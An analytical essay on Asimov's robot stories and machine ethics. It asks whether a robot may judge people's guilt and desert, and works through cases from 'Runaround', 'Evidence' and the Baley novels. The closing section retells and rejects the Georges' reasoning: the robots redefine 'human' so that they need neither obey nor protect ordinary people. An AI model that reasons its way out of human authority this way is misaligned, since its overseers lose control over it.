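# May a Robot Judge People? Moral Judgement of Human Conduct in Asimov's Laws and Machine Ethics

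## Asimov's Laws and what it means to judge a person

The Three Laws of Robotics are rules that the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov (1920–1992) gave to the robots in his stories. They require a robot to keep people from harm, to obey people and to preserve itself, in that order of priority. Roboticists and philosophers still use them as a starting point in machine ethics, the study of how a machine should act when its actions affect people. A machine with a duty to protect people will encounter some who injure others or order someone else to do it, and its designers have to decide what it may conclude about them. It might conclude only that such a person is dangerous, or it might also conclude that he is doing wrong, or that he deserves to suffer for it.

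### The wording and the ranking

Asimov (1942), in *Runaround*, set out all three Laws together for the first time. Two engineers stranded on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, recite them while they try to work out why their robot has not come back from an errand:

- **First Law:** a robot "may not injure a human being", nor may it, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
- **Second Law:** it must "obey the orders given it by human beings", unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
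- **Third Law:** it must "protect its own existence", so far as the First and Second Laws permit.

The second half of the First Law, the inaction clause, requires a robot to watch for danger to humans and step in. Without this clause, a robot could satisfy the Law by standing still.

In the story, each Law sets up a "potential" in the robot's positronic brain (Asimov's invented hardware), and the stronger potential wins. Donovan casually orders the robot, Speedy, to fetch selenium from a pool, so the pull of the Second Law is weak. Speedy's Third Law has been strengthened because it is an expensive model, and volcanic gas near the pool corrodes iron. At a certain distance the two potentials cancel out, and Speedy circles the pool for hours. The engineers release more gas to drive it off, but this only moves the point of balance. Powell then walks out into sunlight that his suit can withstand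 for about twenty minutes. The antique robot that carried him there must not move without a rider, but it moves toward him anyway and keeps coming when he shouts "I order you to stop!" Speedy also breaks out of its circle and carries him to the shade.

Powell had walked into that danger on purpose. A human rescuer might have thought him reckless, but the robots respond to the danger regardless of how he got there. The men, meanwhile, assign blame freely. Donovan calls it criminal that anyone sent them to Mercury with one robot, Powell tells him he is being unfair, and at the end Powell says the whole affair was not Speedy's fault. Speedy apologises at length for its own part, but no robot judges a man.

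Four decades later, in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov added the Zeroth Law, which overrides these three. As quoted in SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*, it says that a robot "may not harm humanity", or allow humanity to come to harm "by inaction". In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, the technology consultant Roger Clarke (1993) quotes the novel with "injure" instead of "harm", which doesn't affect the ranking. A robot may therefore injure a person if sparing that person would violate the Zeroth Law.

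### Where the Laws came from

Asimov credited John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, with formulating all three Laws in a conversation in December 1940. According to the SF Encyclopedia, Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's robot stories, starting with one published that September. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since Asimov had been writing robots that behaved as if they followed such rules, and Campbell put the rules into words.

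The inaction clause seems to have reached print later than the ban on injury. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Law of Robotics* collects dated quotations. In the one from *Liar!* (May 1941), a character describes the "fundamental law" of all robots as a ban on injuring human beings, even when another human orders it, but he mentions no duty to rescue anyone. That duty appears by March 1942, in *Runaround*.

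Asimov explained in his autobiography that a poem had prompted the First Law's clause on inaction. Arthur Hugh Clough's *The Latest Decalogue*, published in 1862, rewrites the Ten Commandments for people who want to be respectable without giving anything up. They will worship no graven images except the currency, and they will not steal, because cheating is more profitable. The commandment on killing reads, "Thou shalt not kill; but need'st not strive / Officiously to keep alive". Clough was mocking a morality in which people need only avoid doing wrong themselves. A robot forbidden only to injure people would have had that morality, so Asimov also forbade it to let them come to harm through inaction.

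Asimov thought of his Laws as ordinary engineering. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, he wrote in a 1964 collection that he had grown tired of stories in which artificial creatures turn on their makers, and pointed out that people build safeguards into everything from stairs to knives to steam engines. Inside Science, a science news service, quotes a 1980 essay in which he called his robots "sympathetic because they couldn't help it". A knife guard keeps the user's fingers off the blade whether the user is a cook or a murderer. The First Law covers far more, since it also protects bystanders, but it too applies regardless of a person's character.

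The Three Laws, 61 words long by Asimov's count, include *injure*, *harm*, *obey*, *orders*, *protect* and *existence*, but no words of moral judgement such as *wrong*, *guilty*, *innocent* or *deserve*. The First Law protects "a human being", with no exception for bad people. In a later story, Asimov turned this omission into an outright ban on judging whether a person deserves death.

### What a story can test

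Clarke treats the robot stories as a "gedankenexperiment", or thought experiment, taking the design as given and working out what follows from it. On this reading, *Runaround* exposes a defect in the design. If two rules can vary in strength, they can end up equally strong, and the machine then does neither of the things its makers wanted. Clarke compares it to Buridan's ass, the donkey in the philosophical example that cannot choose between two equally good options. Even if nobody builds the robot, an invented case counts against a rule as long as the reader agrees that the rule would produce that result.

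Asimov's stories are not evidence of how an actual machine would behave. He decides that his robots recognise danger and that the Laws are built too deeply into their brains to be ignored. Clarke remarks that this is enough for a novelist, whereas an engineer would have to make sure that every robot had the Laws and complied with them. Asimov also needed plots, and he was pleased to find "just enough ambiguity" in the Laws to keep supplying them. The number of robots that go wrong in his books therefore doesn't indicate how often real ones would.

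### Three judgements and a man with a knife

Asimov's robots exercise judgement in the sense of estimating harm, which is different from judging a person as a court or a parent does. In the earliest story, which Clarke cites, a tractor is about to run down a girl named Gloria, and the robot Robbie snatches her up so fast that it knocks the breath out of her. Robbie has compared two injuries and chosen the smaller.

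A *harm judgement* is an estimate of what injury will follow from an act or from doing nothing. It can be about a tractor or a falling rock as well as a person. A *wrongness judgement* is a finding that a person's act breaks a moral rule. Making one usually requires knowing what the person meant to do and whether he had permission. A *desert judgement* is a finding that a person deserves blame, punishment or less protection because of what he did. It requires that he was responsible for the act, which is why a small child can break a rule without deserving punishment.

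A machine could have some of these capacities without the others. Clarke describes a robot in one of the novels that regards an unjust law as a contradiction in terms and, when a man brings up mercy and forgiveness, replies that it is not "acquainted with those words". Such a robot could check whether a man's conduct complied with a statute, but it could not consider whether he deserved leniency.

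Suppose a robot enters a room and sees a man raise a knife over another man lying on a table. The man with the knife may be an attacker, a surgeon or an actor in rehearsal.

The robot can largely decide what to do here from harm judgements. If the man with the knife is an attacker, the blade will wound or kill someone, and gripping his wrist prevents that. If he is a surgeon, the blade will also cut, but the patient will be worse off without the operation, and seizing the surgeon's wrist mid-incision could be fatal. If he is an actor, the knife is a prop and there is no harm to prevent. The robot does have to infer the man's intentions to tell these cases apart, but it can do so purely to predict what will happen. The surgical gown, the script on the chair and the shouting are all evidence about where the blade will go. An intention to kill matters because it makes a death likely, and the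 robot can take it into account without blaming the man.

In these plain versions the three judgements point the same way, which makes it easy to mistake one for another. Small changes to the scene pull them apart:

| The man with the knife | Will someone be worse off if the robot does nothing? | Is he acting wrongly? | Does he deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surgeon whose patient has consented | No | No | No |
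| Actor with a prop | No | No | No |
| Actor whose prop someone has secretly swapped for a real knife | Yes | No | No |
| Attacker who has picked up the prop by mistake | No, on this occasion | Yes | Yes |
| Surgeon saving the life of a patient who refused the operation | Not in bodily terms | Yes, on most views | Probably, though his motive counts in his favour |
| Man in a delirium who has a real knife | Yes | His act is of a kind that morality forbids | No |

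A robot that makes only harm judgements will stop the unlucky actor, which is correct, and will stop the delirious man without judging his guilt, which also seems correct. It will not stop the attacker with the prop unless he finds a weapon that can do harm, and it will let the surgeon continue against his patient's will.

The refused operation is the difficult case because the answer depends on what "harm" means. If harm is bodily injury, the robot has no reason to interfere. One could reply that overriding a man's refusal also harms him, even if it improves his health. But a robot that counts this as harm has to know who is entitled to refuse what, so its estimate of harm now includes a moral rule. Asimov used the word broadly in his own stories. Clarke describes a mind-reading robot that tells people what they want to hear because it takes the First Law to cover their feelings. Recognising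 a knife wound as an injury requires no theory of rights, but the further "harm" extends beyond such cases, the weaker the claim that judging harm involves no moral judgement.

### From judging to acting

The robot's conclusion about the man is separate from how it acts towards him. It might stop him, refuse to help him, rebuke him, report him or punish him, and these acts do not all need the same justification.

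A robot can stop a man from hurting someone, or refuse his orders, solely because it judges that harm would follow. If he orders it to hand over a knife or stand back, the Second Law does not require it to obey when injury would result. The antique robot on Mercury disobeyed Powell for this reason, and it plainly had no complaint against him.

Telling the actor "that knife is real" warns him by stating a fact about danger, but telling the attacker that he ought to be ashamed is a rebuke. It asserts that he has done wrong and is to blame for it, which no forecast of injury does, however accurate.

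A robot may or may not judge a person when it reports something. A call for help reports a danger, while a complaint to the police usually names an offender, although the robot could also describe what it saw and let the police decide whether anyone did wrong.

Punishment in the ordinary sense means making a person suffer for what he has done, so it requires a desert judgement. The First Law as written forbids any punishment that injures. If hurt feelings count as injury, as the mind-reading robot assumed, the law also forbids a harsh rebuke.

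A robot could therefore grip the man's wrist because of either judgement, and an onlooker could not tell which. Once the knife is on the floor and the danger is over, a robot that acted on a harm judgement has a reason to let go, whereas one that acted on a desert judgement has a reason to keep hold of him or do something worse.

The plain knife case suggests that a robot can meet a duty to prevent harm using harm judgements alone, because it needs to know only where the blade is going and what would happen if it stepped in. This is less certain in other cases. The word "harm" may carry moral content, as the refused operation suggests. The inaction clause also requires the robot to predict what people will do, and some of the best evidence for those predictions is people's past conduct, which is also the evidence for blaming them. If harm judgements are still enough, designers could in principle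 build a robot that protects people without morally judging anyone. Otherwise, the clause that Asimov added to make his robots better than Clough's hypocrites also commits them to a kind of judgement that the Laws do not mention.

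## Stopping a wrongdoer without finding him guilty

The ban on judging who deserves death comes up in *Evidence* (1946), a story Asimov later collected in *I, Robot*. A lawyer named Stephen Byerley is about to run for mayor, and a political fixer, Francis Quinn, wants to stop him. Quinn's investigators have never seen Byerley eat, drink or sleep, so Quinn decides he must be a robot, which would end his candidacy. He takes the charge to Alfred Lanning, the retired research director of the only company that makes positronic robots. Quinn threatens to publish the charge without proof, and let the company deal with the scandal, unless Lanning helps to prove it.

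Susan Calvin, the company's robopsychologist, tells Quinn that Byerley must be human if he breaks any of the Three Laws. If he keeps them all, he may be a robot, or he "may simply be a very good man", since good people also protect others, defer to proper authority and look after themselves. Lanning then tries to think of something Byerley does that a robot could not, and thinks of his work as district attorney.

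### Lanning's objection and Calvin's answer

Lanning objects that a prosecutor does people "infinite harm". He includes sentencing them to death, which is the judge's job, and Calvin later uses that distinction. Quinn wants Byerley to be a robot, so he defends Byerley's record as a prosecutor. Byerley boasts that he has never prosecuted an innocent man, and he has left scores of suspects untried because the evidence did not satisfy him, even though he could probably have persuaded a jury to convict them.

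Lanning answers that this makes no difference, because the Laws make no exception for guilty humans. "A robot may not judge whether a human being deserves death," he says. "It is not for him to decide." The robot may not harm a human, whether "variety skunk, or variety angel".

Lanning mentions the skunk and the angel in a ban on *harming* people. The robot's duty to *protect* a skunk comes from the inaction clause. It is less clear what Lanning means by "judge". He could mean that a robot may not even form the opinion that someone deserves to die, or only that it may not act on that opinion. His next sentence, about deciding, suggests that he means action, and nothing in the Three Laws regulates a robot's opinions. A robot could privately think that a murderer deserved death and still keep every Law, provided it guarded him as carefully as anyone else. Lanning denies robots the authority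 to judge, however capable of it they are. Calvin later recounts a theory that Byerley's brain had the greatest capacity yet for "forming judgments in ethical problems", which she calls the highest function that robots have developed.

Calvin replies with the case of a robot that comes upon a madman about to set fire to a house with people in it. Lanning agrees that the robot would stop him. She then asks what happens if the only way to stop him is to kill him, and answers that the robot would do its best not to. If he died anyway, the robot would need psychotherapy and might go mad, because it would have broken the First Law to follow it "in a higher sense".

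The arsonist in Calvin's example is a madman, who does not deserve to die and probably isn't to blame for anything. The robot kills him because other people will burn if it doesn't. It would have exactly the same reason to act if a sane man were burning the house for the insurance money. So Calvin accepts Lanning's premise that guilt does not count, and rejects only his conclusion that a robot can never do a person serious harm. A harm judgement is enough to stop the arsonist, and in the extreme case to kill him.

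Her answer requires ranking the two halves of the First Law, which its text does not do. The Law bans both injuring people and letting them come to harm, and the robot outside the house must break one of these bans. Clarke remarks that the Law "does not even contemplate" a single terrorist who threatens many lives. He collects passages in which Asimov later filled the gap, mostly by comparing the number of people at risk. In one, a machine may harm a person only minimally, and only to save a greater number. In another, a character explains that "we go by numbers" because weighing people's talent, intelligence or usefulness would take a robot so long that it could not act.

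Comparing the number of lives at stake works in Calvin's example because one man is outside the house and several people are inside. If only one person were inside, the robot would have to choose between one death and another, with no reason to prefer either. Clarke lists a case of this kind among the deadlocks that can arise within a single Law. Now suppose there are two sane arsonists, the robot can stop them only by killing both, and one person is asleep upstairs. A robot that compares only numbers has to let the house burn. Most of us think the sleeper has a better claim to live than either arsonist, but the robot cannot take that into account.

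### Who does the harm when a prosecutor wins

Having made room for a robot that kills, Calvin turns to the prosecutor, whose case she thinks is easier. Her argument has four steps:

1. Byerley has killed nobody himself.
2. He exposes facts which may show that a particular person is dangerous to society.
3. He thereby protects the greater number, and so follows the First Law "at maximum potential".
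4. The jury decides on guilt, the judge passes sentence, the jailer imprisons and the executioner kills.

These steps contain two defences: that other people do the harm, and that the harm is worth doing because it protects more people than it hurts. Calvin treats them as one, but they don't depend on each other, and only the second has much chance of being consistent with Asimov's Laws.

The First Law's inaction clause undermines the defence that other people do the harm, because it makes no exception for harm done by a human with a warrant. A robot that must pull a man out from under a falling rock must also pull him away from an executioner. Even a robot sweeping the corridor outside the death cell would have a First Law reason to step in. A robot prosecutor has at least as much reason, since it started the case, knows the penalty and could have dropped the charge.

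A human prosecutor can use this defence with more success. Jurors and judges make up their own minds and have the authority to acquit, and we normally hold people responsible for their own decisions. A robot that only reports an offence to the police might offer a similar defence. But the First Law is about whether someone comes to harm, regardless of who is responsible, so the robot can't defend itself by pointing to the jury.

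That leaves the greater number. Suppose that a conviction would do the accused harm *H* and prevent an expected harm *D* that he would otherwise do to other people. Let *p* be the probability that the jury convicts. Ignoring the strain of the trial itself, a prosecution causes an expected harm of *pH* and prevents an expected harm of *pD*. A robot that counts harm should prosecute if *pD* is greater than *pH*. Since *p* appears on both sides, it cancels, and the robot should prosecute if *D* is greater than *H*.

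So the uncertainty of the verdict does not excuse the robot. A one-in-ten chance of conviction reduces the harm to the accused and the protection of everyone else by the same proportion. Guilt matters to the calculation only as evidence for *D*, because a man who has killed once may be more likely than others to kill again.

This calculation fits part of Byerley's record well. If a prison can hold a murderer securely, executing him does him further harm and gives other people little further protection, so a prosecutor who weighed harms this way would not ask for the death penalty. Calvin has found that Byerley never demanded it in his closing speeches. He has also spoken in favour of abolishing capital punishment, and he gives money to institutes that study the neurophysiology of criminals. She thinks he believes in curing crime rather than punishing it. She also says that a very decent human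 being would act the same way, so his record does not settle whether he is a robot.

The sum fits less well when someone is guilty but no longer dangerous. Suppose a woman poisoned her husband thirty years ago and is now bedridden. *D* is close to zero, so the robot drops the case. The husband's family would complain that she is escaping what she deserves, and the robot could not answer them, because its sum leaves out desert. It could add deterrence by counting the people who will not be murdered because her conviction frightened somebody else. But deterrence depends on what the public believes. If the evidence against an innocent man were convincing enough, convicting him would deter just as well, and sometimes the sum would favour it. Counting harm therefore does not guarantee Byerley's refusal to prosecute the innocent.

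Calvin also understates how much judging a prosecutor's job involves. She says that Byerley has done nothing but "determine truth and aid society". Yet he decided, without a jury, that scores of suspects should not stand trial. To charge a man with murder, a prosecutor normally has to conclude that he intentionally killed someone. The prosecutor is then judging that the man's conduct fits a legal definition of wrongdoing, which is more than predicting injury but does not settle what the man deserves.

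Asimov never confirms that a robot did this job. Byerley wins the election by punching a heckler in front of a huge crowd, and Calvin announces that he is human. Later she points out to him that a robot could strike a man without breaking the First Law if the man was another robot. She believes that Byerley was a robot, but he had his body atomised at death and left no proof. The story therefore offers only an expert's argument that a robot prosecutor could obey the Laws, and that argument works only to the extent that the prisoner really is a danger to others.

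### A poisoning in two halves

Asimov returned to divided harm in *The Naked Sun*, a detective novel serialised in a magazine in 1956 and published as a book in 1957 (Milicia, 2019, *The Caves of Steel and The Naked Sun*). Its detective, Elijah Baley, works out how a murderer could poison someone using two robots that both obey the First Law. The murderer gives one robot a liquid to add to a drink and assures it that the liquid is harmless. He tells another robot, which knows nothing about the liquid, to serve the drink. The victim swallows the poison, although neither robot expects its actions to hurt anyone.

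Baley concludes that the First Law covers only harm the robot knows about, though the usual wording leaves this out. A robot will do nothing that *to its knowledge* will harm a human being, and it will not *knowingly* let one come to harm.

The poisoner splits the work between two robots, as a court splits its work between prosecutor, jury and executioner, but his plan succeeds only because the split keeps both robots ignorant. If the second robot learns what is in the glass, it will refuse to serve it, even though another robot mixed the poison and the victim would drink it himself. A district attorney is like the second robot after it has learned about the poison, because he knows the penalty for murder and how often he wins. Baley's correction excuses robots that have been deceived, so Calvin cannot use it to defend Byerley.

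A designer could borrow the poisoner's method by building one machine to match fingerprints and another to draft the charge, and telling neither what happens to people after a conviction. Each machine would obey the First Law as Baley corrects it, but the prisoner would be no safer. It would be odd to praise the machines for their restraint, since they would comply only because someone had withheld the relevant facts.

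The obvious repair is to make the robot answerable for harm it ought to suspect, as well as harm it knows about. The difficulty is deciding how much suspicion is enough. A robot waiter could not do its job if it refused to carry any drink it had not tested, but almost any poisoner could use it if it refused only when certain of harm. Between these extremes, the robot has to judge whether a person who says a drink is harmless is telling the truth, as well as judging the drink itself. This need not be a moral verdict, since a bank clerk can check a signature without thinking badly of the customer. But the robot now has to form a view about people to find out where the harm is coming from.

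### When the defence costs more than the attack

Counting harm favours the people we would want the robot to save in the burning house, but it may not do so in an ordinary fight. Clarke grants that a robot could be clever enough to tell an attacker from the person he is attacking, but argues that the First Law gives it no means of distinguishing a "good" person from a "bad" one. The robot may therefore have to hold back the good person's self-defence to protect the bad one. He adds that the Law would make it difficult for robots to discipline children and prisoners, which would limit their use in nurseries and prisons.

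Clarke gives no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. A man is about to beat a woman, which would do her 8 units of harm. She is holding a heavy lamp. She can stop him only by hitting him with it, which would do him 10 units of harm. A robot standing behind her cannot reach the man in time, but it can take the lamp.

| What the robot does | Harm to the woman | Harm to the attacker | Total |
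|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Takes the lamp from her | 8 | 0 | 8 |

A robot that considers only harm takes the lamp. It has correctly estimated both injuries and chosen the smaller, as Robbie did with Gloria. But it has disarmed someone who did nothing to start the fight, in order to protect a man who could end the danger by walking away.

There are several ways to avoid this result without mentioning guilt, and some of them work part of the time.

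One option is to treat harm that the robot does as worse than harm that it allows. Clarke quotes a later novel in which harm through an active deed "outweighs, in general, harm through passivity". If the robot multiplies the harm its actions cause by a weight *w*, taking the lamp counts as 8*w* and leaving the woman alone still counts as 10, so the robot leaves her alone whenever *w* is greater than 1.25. But the weight depends on whether the robot acts, not on who is attacking whom. In a case where the woman has no lamp, the beating might do her 10 units of harm, and the robot could stop the man with a blow that does him 8. If *w* is 1.5, the blow counts as 12, so the robot does not intervene, and the same weight now protects the attacker.

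Another approach is to count future harm. A man who gets away with a beating may give another one. If leaving him unhurt raises the chance of a second beating, also worth 8 units, by 30 percentage points, then taking the lamp adds 2.4 units of expected harm. This brings the total to 10.4, so the robot leaves the lamp alone. The assumption that he may attack again will often be realistic. But the approach fails when the attacker hates only this woman and is emigrating the next morning, and it seems wrong that her freedom to defend herself should depend on whether he is leaving the country.

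We could also count her terror, and her helplessness when a machine takes away her only means of defence. These are real harms, and a robot that left them out would estimate the harm badly. But the attacker may be frightened of the lamp, too. If we give her fear extra weight because he has no business hitting her, we have added a moral rule to the measurement.

The most promising repair is for the robot to predict what would happen if each of them stopped. Nobody would get hurt if the man stopped, but the woman would if she stopped, so he is the source of the danger and the robot should leave her free to deal with him. The robot needs only predictions to apply this test, and the result can change as the fight goes on. If the man falls unconscious and she keeps hitting him, she becomes the source of the danger, and the robot should then take the lamp.

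The test fails when a police officer is dragging a struggling burglar to a car. If the officer let go, nobody would be hurt at that moment, so the robot would class the officer as the attacker. To tell an arrest from a kidnapping, the robot has to know who is entitled to restrain whom. That requires a judgement about wrongness, or at least a legal one, rather than a judgement about harm.

### Whether guilt should count

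If the robot is allowed to recognise that an attack is wrongful, it could still ignore whether the attacker is to blame, or it could give a guilty attacker less protection than an innocent one.

The argument for ignoring blame is that the woman may use the lamp because the man is about to violate her rights. If he were delirious with fever, he would not be to blame, but it still seems that she may hit him rather than take the beating. If she may defend herself against a blameless man, even in a way that harms him more than her, then her right to do so cannot depend on his being to blame. A robot could follow this rule without judging the man's character.

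The case for counting blame is that it seems to affect how much harm she should accept. Suppose she could escape the delirious man with a bad bruise. Many people would say she ought to accept the bruise rather than fracture a sick man's skull. Fewer would say so if he were sober and had come to the house to beat her. A man who took a drug knowing it had made him violent before would fall somewhere in between.

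We can express the disagreement as a discount, a fraction *r* by which the robot multiplies the harm to the attacker before comparing it with the harm to the victim. The robot leaves the lamp alone when 10*r* is less than 8, which means *r* is below 0.8. A robot that only counts harm uses an *r* of 1 for everybody. If only the woman's rights matter, all three men get the same low *r*. If responsibility matters as well, the sober man might get 0.2, the man who took the drug 0.5 and the delirious man 0.9.

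These figures are invented, but the last one exposes a problem. At 0.9 the robot takes the lamp, and the woman is beaten because her attacker is ill. Anyone who wants responsibility to count must either explain why she should suffer for his fever or keep *r* below 0.8 even for people who are wholly innocent. Those who think blame is irrelevant still have to account for the case of the bruise. Probably the best explanation is that she ought to accept the bruise out of consideration for a sick man, but that a robot should not force her to.

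This second position looks safer for a robot, which would have a second or two to decide whether the man in the doorway was feverish, drugged or vicious. A wrong guess about his state of mind could leave the woman without her only defence. A single discount for all wrongful attackers is a little harsh on the delirious man, but it avoids that mistake. On either view, the discount needs a limit. The robot should not let her kill a man to stop him from shoving her, so *r* can never be zero.

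A single discount is compatible with Lanning's ban. The delirious man gets the same discount as the sober one, so the robot isn't treating either as deserving it. Once the man backs away, harm to him also counts in full again, however badly he behaved a minute earlier. But the robot must still find that he was attacking her wrongfully.

### A robot that applies the law

A robot could get that finding from the law, which already distinguishes arrest from kidnapping and self-defence from assault. The robot could then enforce the law and leave the morality to the legislature. Asimov created such a robot in *The Caves of Steel* (1954), whose sequel is *The Naked Sun*. In the novel, people on Earth live in enclosed Cities and resent robots. The Spacers, from richer colonies on other planets, have an outpost beside New York, where someone has murdered a Spacer roboticist. Baley has to investigate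 with R. Daneel Olivaw, a robot that looks exactly like the victim.

Early in the novel, Baley wrongly accuses Daneel of being a man in disguise. Part of his evidence is that Daneel stopped a near-riot by pointing a blaster (a ray gun) at the crowd. Baley argues that a robot could not go so far against the spirit of the First Law, even if it never meant to fire. Dr Fastolfe, a Spacer expert on robots, answers that a robot's mind recognises only the letter of the Law. The threat was necessary to prevent a riot, so it prevented harm, and Daneel has said that he would not have fired under any circumstances. Daneel judged that a riot would cause harm and prevented it with a bluff, without finding anyone in the crowd guilty.

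Baley's other evidence is that Daneel claims to have a drive for justice, which Fastolfe had installed three days earlier. Baley says that justice is an abstraction and only a human can use the term. Fastolfe agrees, if justice means "the rendering of each man his due", because nobody yet knows how to build a human grasp of abstractions into a positronic brain. He is ruling out something very close to a desert judgement. Daneel defines justice much more narrowly, as "that which exists when all the laws are enforced".

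Daneel considers an unjust law a contradiction in terms because he equates justice with enforcing the laws, which leaves no standard outside them by which a law could be unjust. Fastolfe points out that humans do have such a standard, and he warns Baley not to confuse their justice with Daneel's.

The narrow definition has advantages. Legal systems commonly let people defend themselves with reasonable force, so a robot that applied the law would usually let the woman keep her lamp. The robot also would not have to invent a value for *r*, because legislators and courts have already decided, in public and in advance, that an attacker loses some of his protection. Anyone who dislikes the value can take the objection to them.

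But the word "reasonable" leaves part of the question open. Is it reasonable to do 10 units of harm to avoid 8? Precedents may settle the common cases, but in the others whoever applies the rule has to use the kind of judgement that Daneel is supposed to lack. Daneel would also have trouble understanding Byerley, who campaigns against the death penalty and so evidently thinks that a valid law can be a bad one. And if a statute required the return of runaway slaves, Daneel's drive for justice would make him want to return them, and only the First Law could stop him.

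The conversation about mercy shows most clearly how far it would do so. Baley tells Daneel the Gospel story of the woman taken in adultery, whom the law condemned to death by stoning. *Journal #3* (2014), a college student's post on the novel, reproduces the end of the exchange. Daneel asks whether the woman was guilty, and when Baley says she was, he asks why nobody stoned her. Baley answers that the accusers felt unable to after what Jesus had told them, and that there is something higher than the justice Daneel has been filled with. He calls it mercy and forgiveness, two words Daneel does not know.

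Clarke cites this conversation as an example of the cultural differences that might separate robots from people. It also shows a conflict within Daneel. His definition of justice required the stoning, but stoning kills, and the novel describes the First Law as so deep in every robot's circuits that nothing could displace it. Had Daneel been there, he would have had to protect the woman from the crowd, even though he had no concept of mercy and would have had to regard the rescue as a failure of justice. If a bad law imposed a milder penalty than physical injury, such as a fine or the loss of a job, the First Law might protect its victims much less, depending on how broadly the robot understood "harm".

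The end of the novel complicates this account. The killer is Baley's superior, Commissioner Enderby, who meant to destroy Daneel but shot the roboticist by mistake. Baley offers to let Enderby go free if he helps with the Spacers' plan to get people from Earth to settle new planets, and Daneel agrees. Daneel tells Enderby that destroying evil now seems to him less just than converting it into good, and then, according to the TV Tropes entry on the novel, says "Go and sin no more".

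This contradicts Daneel's earlier definition of justice, because a law has gone unenforced and he calls the result *more* just. He must now be measuring justice by something other than the law, so he can also understand how a law could be unjust. Another student essay, *The analysis of a specific important passage*, argues that he reached the idea behind forgiveness through logic, without feeling mercy, by learning to go beyond the literal meaning of words. That fits his remarks, but a couple of sentences at the end of a novel are weak evidence for any account of how his mind has changed.

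Daneel may simply have weighed the consequences, since Enderby is more useful to the Spacers free than in prison, and borrowed Baley's phrase for the result. In that case he has moved from applying the law to weighing benefits, and he still has no idea of forgiveness. If he does mean the phrase, he is judging Enderby more than he did before, because forgiving someone involves making a wrongness judgement and then declining to make him suffer for what he did. A robot that had only ever estimated harm could have let Enderby go, but it could not have forgiven him, because it would not have judged that he did wrong.

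## Deciding whose orders to obey

The Second Law requires a robot to obey "human beings" but does not specify which ones. Suppose a burglar tells a household robot to carry the silver out to his van. Nobody will get hurt, so if "harm" means only bodily injury, the First Law gives the robot no reason to refuse. The Second Law then requires it to obey the burglar just as it would obey the family who bought it. Clarke notes that an intruder could disable a robot guard just by ordering it to wait. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov’s Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, asks whether he would want Osama bin Laden to be able to order his robot about.

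A robot that is allowed to refuse some people's orders needs a way to decide whose to obey, and one obvious way is to judge each person's character.

### Harriman's problem

In *...That Thou Art Mindful of Him* (1974), later collected in *The Complete Robot*, Asimov considers whose orders a robot should obey. The company that makes positronic robots is close to ruin because people on Earth will not accept them. Keith Harriman, its director of research, explains the difficulty to an experimental robot called George Ten. For two centuries the company's robots have worked mainly in space, where experts gave the orders, but on Earth anyone might give one. Harriman asks whether a robot must obey a child, an idiot, a criminal, or a decent, intelligent man who knows too little to foresee what his order will do. He also asks which order it should follow when two people disagree.

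These four people are unreliable for different reasons, but a robot may not need to know which of them it is dealing with. Suppose each tells a robot gardener to empty a drum of weedkiller into a stream. If the robot knows that a village drinks from the stream, it can refuse them all, because the harm is the same whoever gives the order. If the criminal asks for a glass of water, there is nothing wrong with the request. A well-informed robot can often examine the order and ignore the character of the person who gave it. The person matters more when the order is to cut down an oak, because the robot has to know whose tree it is, even though felling it may hurt nobody.

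Harriman's solution is to have the robot assess the person. His JG models, nicknamed George, weigh every human being by sex, age, social and professional position, intelligence, maturity and social responsibility, among other things. They begin by obeying everyone and learn to discriminate as they mature. Opponents of robots, who used to complain that the machines lacked judgement, now object to their judging people. They say a robot has "no right to brand this person or that as inferior" and that it violates B's rights if it takes A's orders in preference to B's. Harriman has no answer, so he asks George Ten to find one.

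The objection is too broad, because whether B has a complaint depends on why the robot preferred A. A hospital porter who follows a nurse's instructions instead of a visitor's is not judging the visitor inferior, but he would be if he ignored the visitor because she was a woman, or poor. Harriman's list includes both sex and social position.

### Counting lives

Earlier robots avoided comparing people's worth by counting them. Harriman describes a choice between harming a talented young artist and doing equivalent harm to five elderly people "of no particular worth". George Ten says at once that the robot should harm the artist, because one is fewer than five. Harriman confirms that the company has always designed robots to "go by numbers", because finer comparisons would take too long.

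That is a weak reason for treating people equally, because it no longer holds once somebody builds a faster brain. The JG robots already consider the "quality" of the people at risk as well as their number, when they have time and enough information. In effect, they multiply the harm to each person by a weight. If everyone has a weight of 1, harming the artist counts as 1 and harming the five elderly people counts as 5. If the artist keeps a weight of 1 but each elderly person gets 0.15, harming all five counts as 0.75, so the robot harms them to spare the artist, even though the injuries are the same as before.

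In the preceding story in the collection, Susan Calvin gives a better reason for counting lives. A colleague needs a witness who heard a robot speak just before an accident destroyed it. He has questioned the scientists, technicians and students who met the robot, but has forgotten the truck driver who took it to the airport. Calvin tells him that he sorts people into categories and dismisses most of them. A robot cannot do that, because the First Law protects any human being: "To a robot, all men are truly equal." On her view, robots count lives because everyone has the same claim to protection, and a faster brain would be no reason to stop counting them.

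Counting doesn't help much with orders, though. Two burglars outnumber one householder.

### How the Georges became human

George Ten asks to discuss the problem with George Nine, the model before him. On his advice, the company starts to build small robotic animals that control pests, which saves it from closure and will gradually get people used to robots. Harriman keeps the two Georges in storage. There, in whispers that take a month, they work out how to apply the Second Law:

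1. To obey human beings, a robot must first define "human being".
2. Appearance is no guide, because two people may look alike although one is responsible and the other malevolent.
3. The Law must therefore mean a human being "fit by mind, character, and knowledge" to give the order. If there are several, the robot obeys the fittest.
4. The First Law protects all human beings, but if every possible action harms someone, the fittest should suffer least.
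5. Bodily form has no bearing on fitness.
6. Each George judges the other to be the fittest reasoning individual he has met.
7. The Georges are therefore human beings within the meaning of the Laws, and they take priority over the rest.

They conclude that robots must neither obey nor protect ordinary people when doing so conflicts with obeying or protecting robots like themselves.

The conclusion does not follow, because the Georges use fitness to choose among human beings in step 3, but by step 7 they use it to decide who counts as human. Suppose a ship's rules require that in an emergency the crew obey the most experienced officer aboard. A passenger with more experience than any of the officers is still not an officer. In the same way, a rule to obey the fittest human gives no reason to obey a fit machine.

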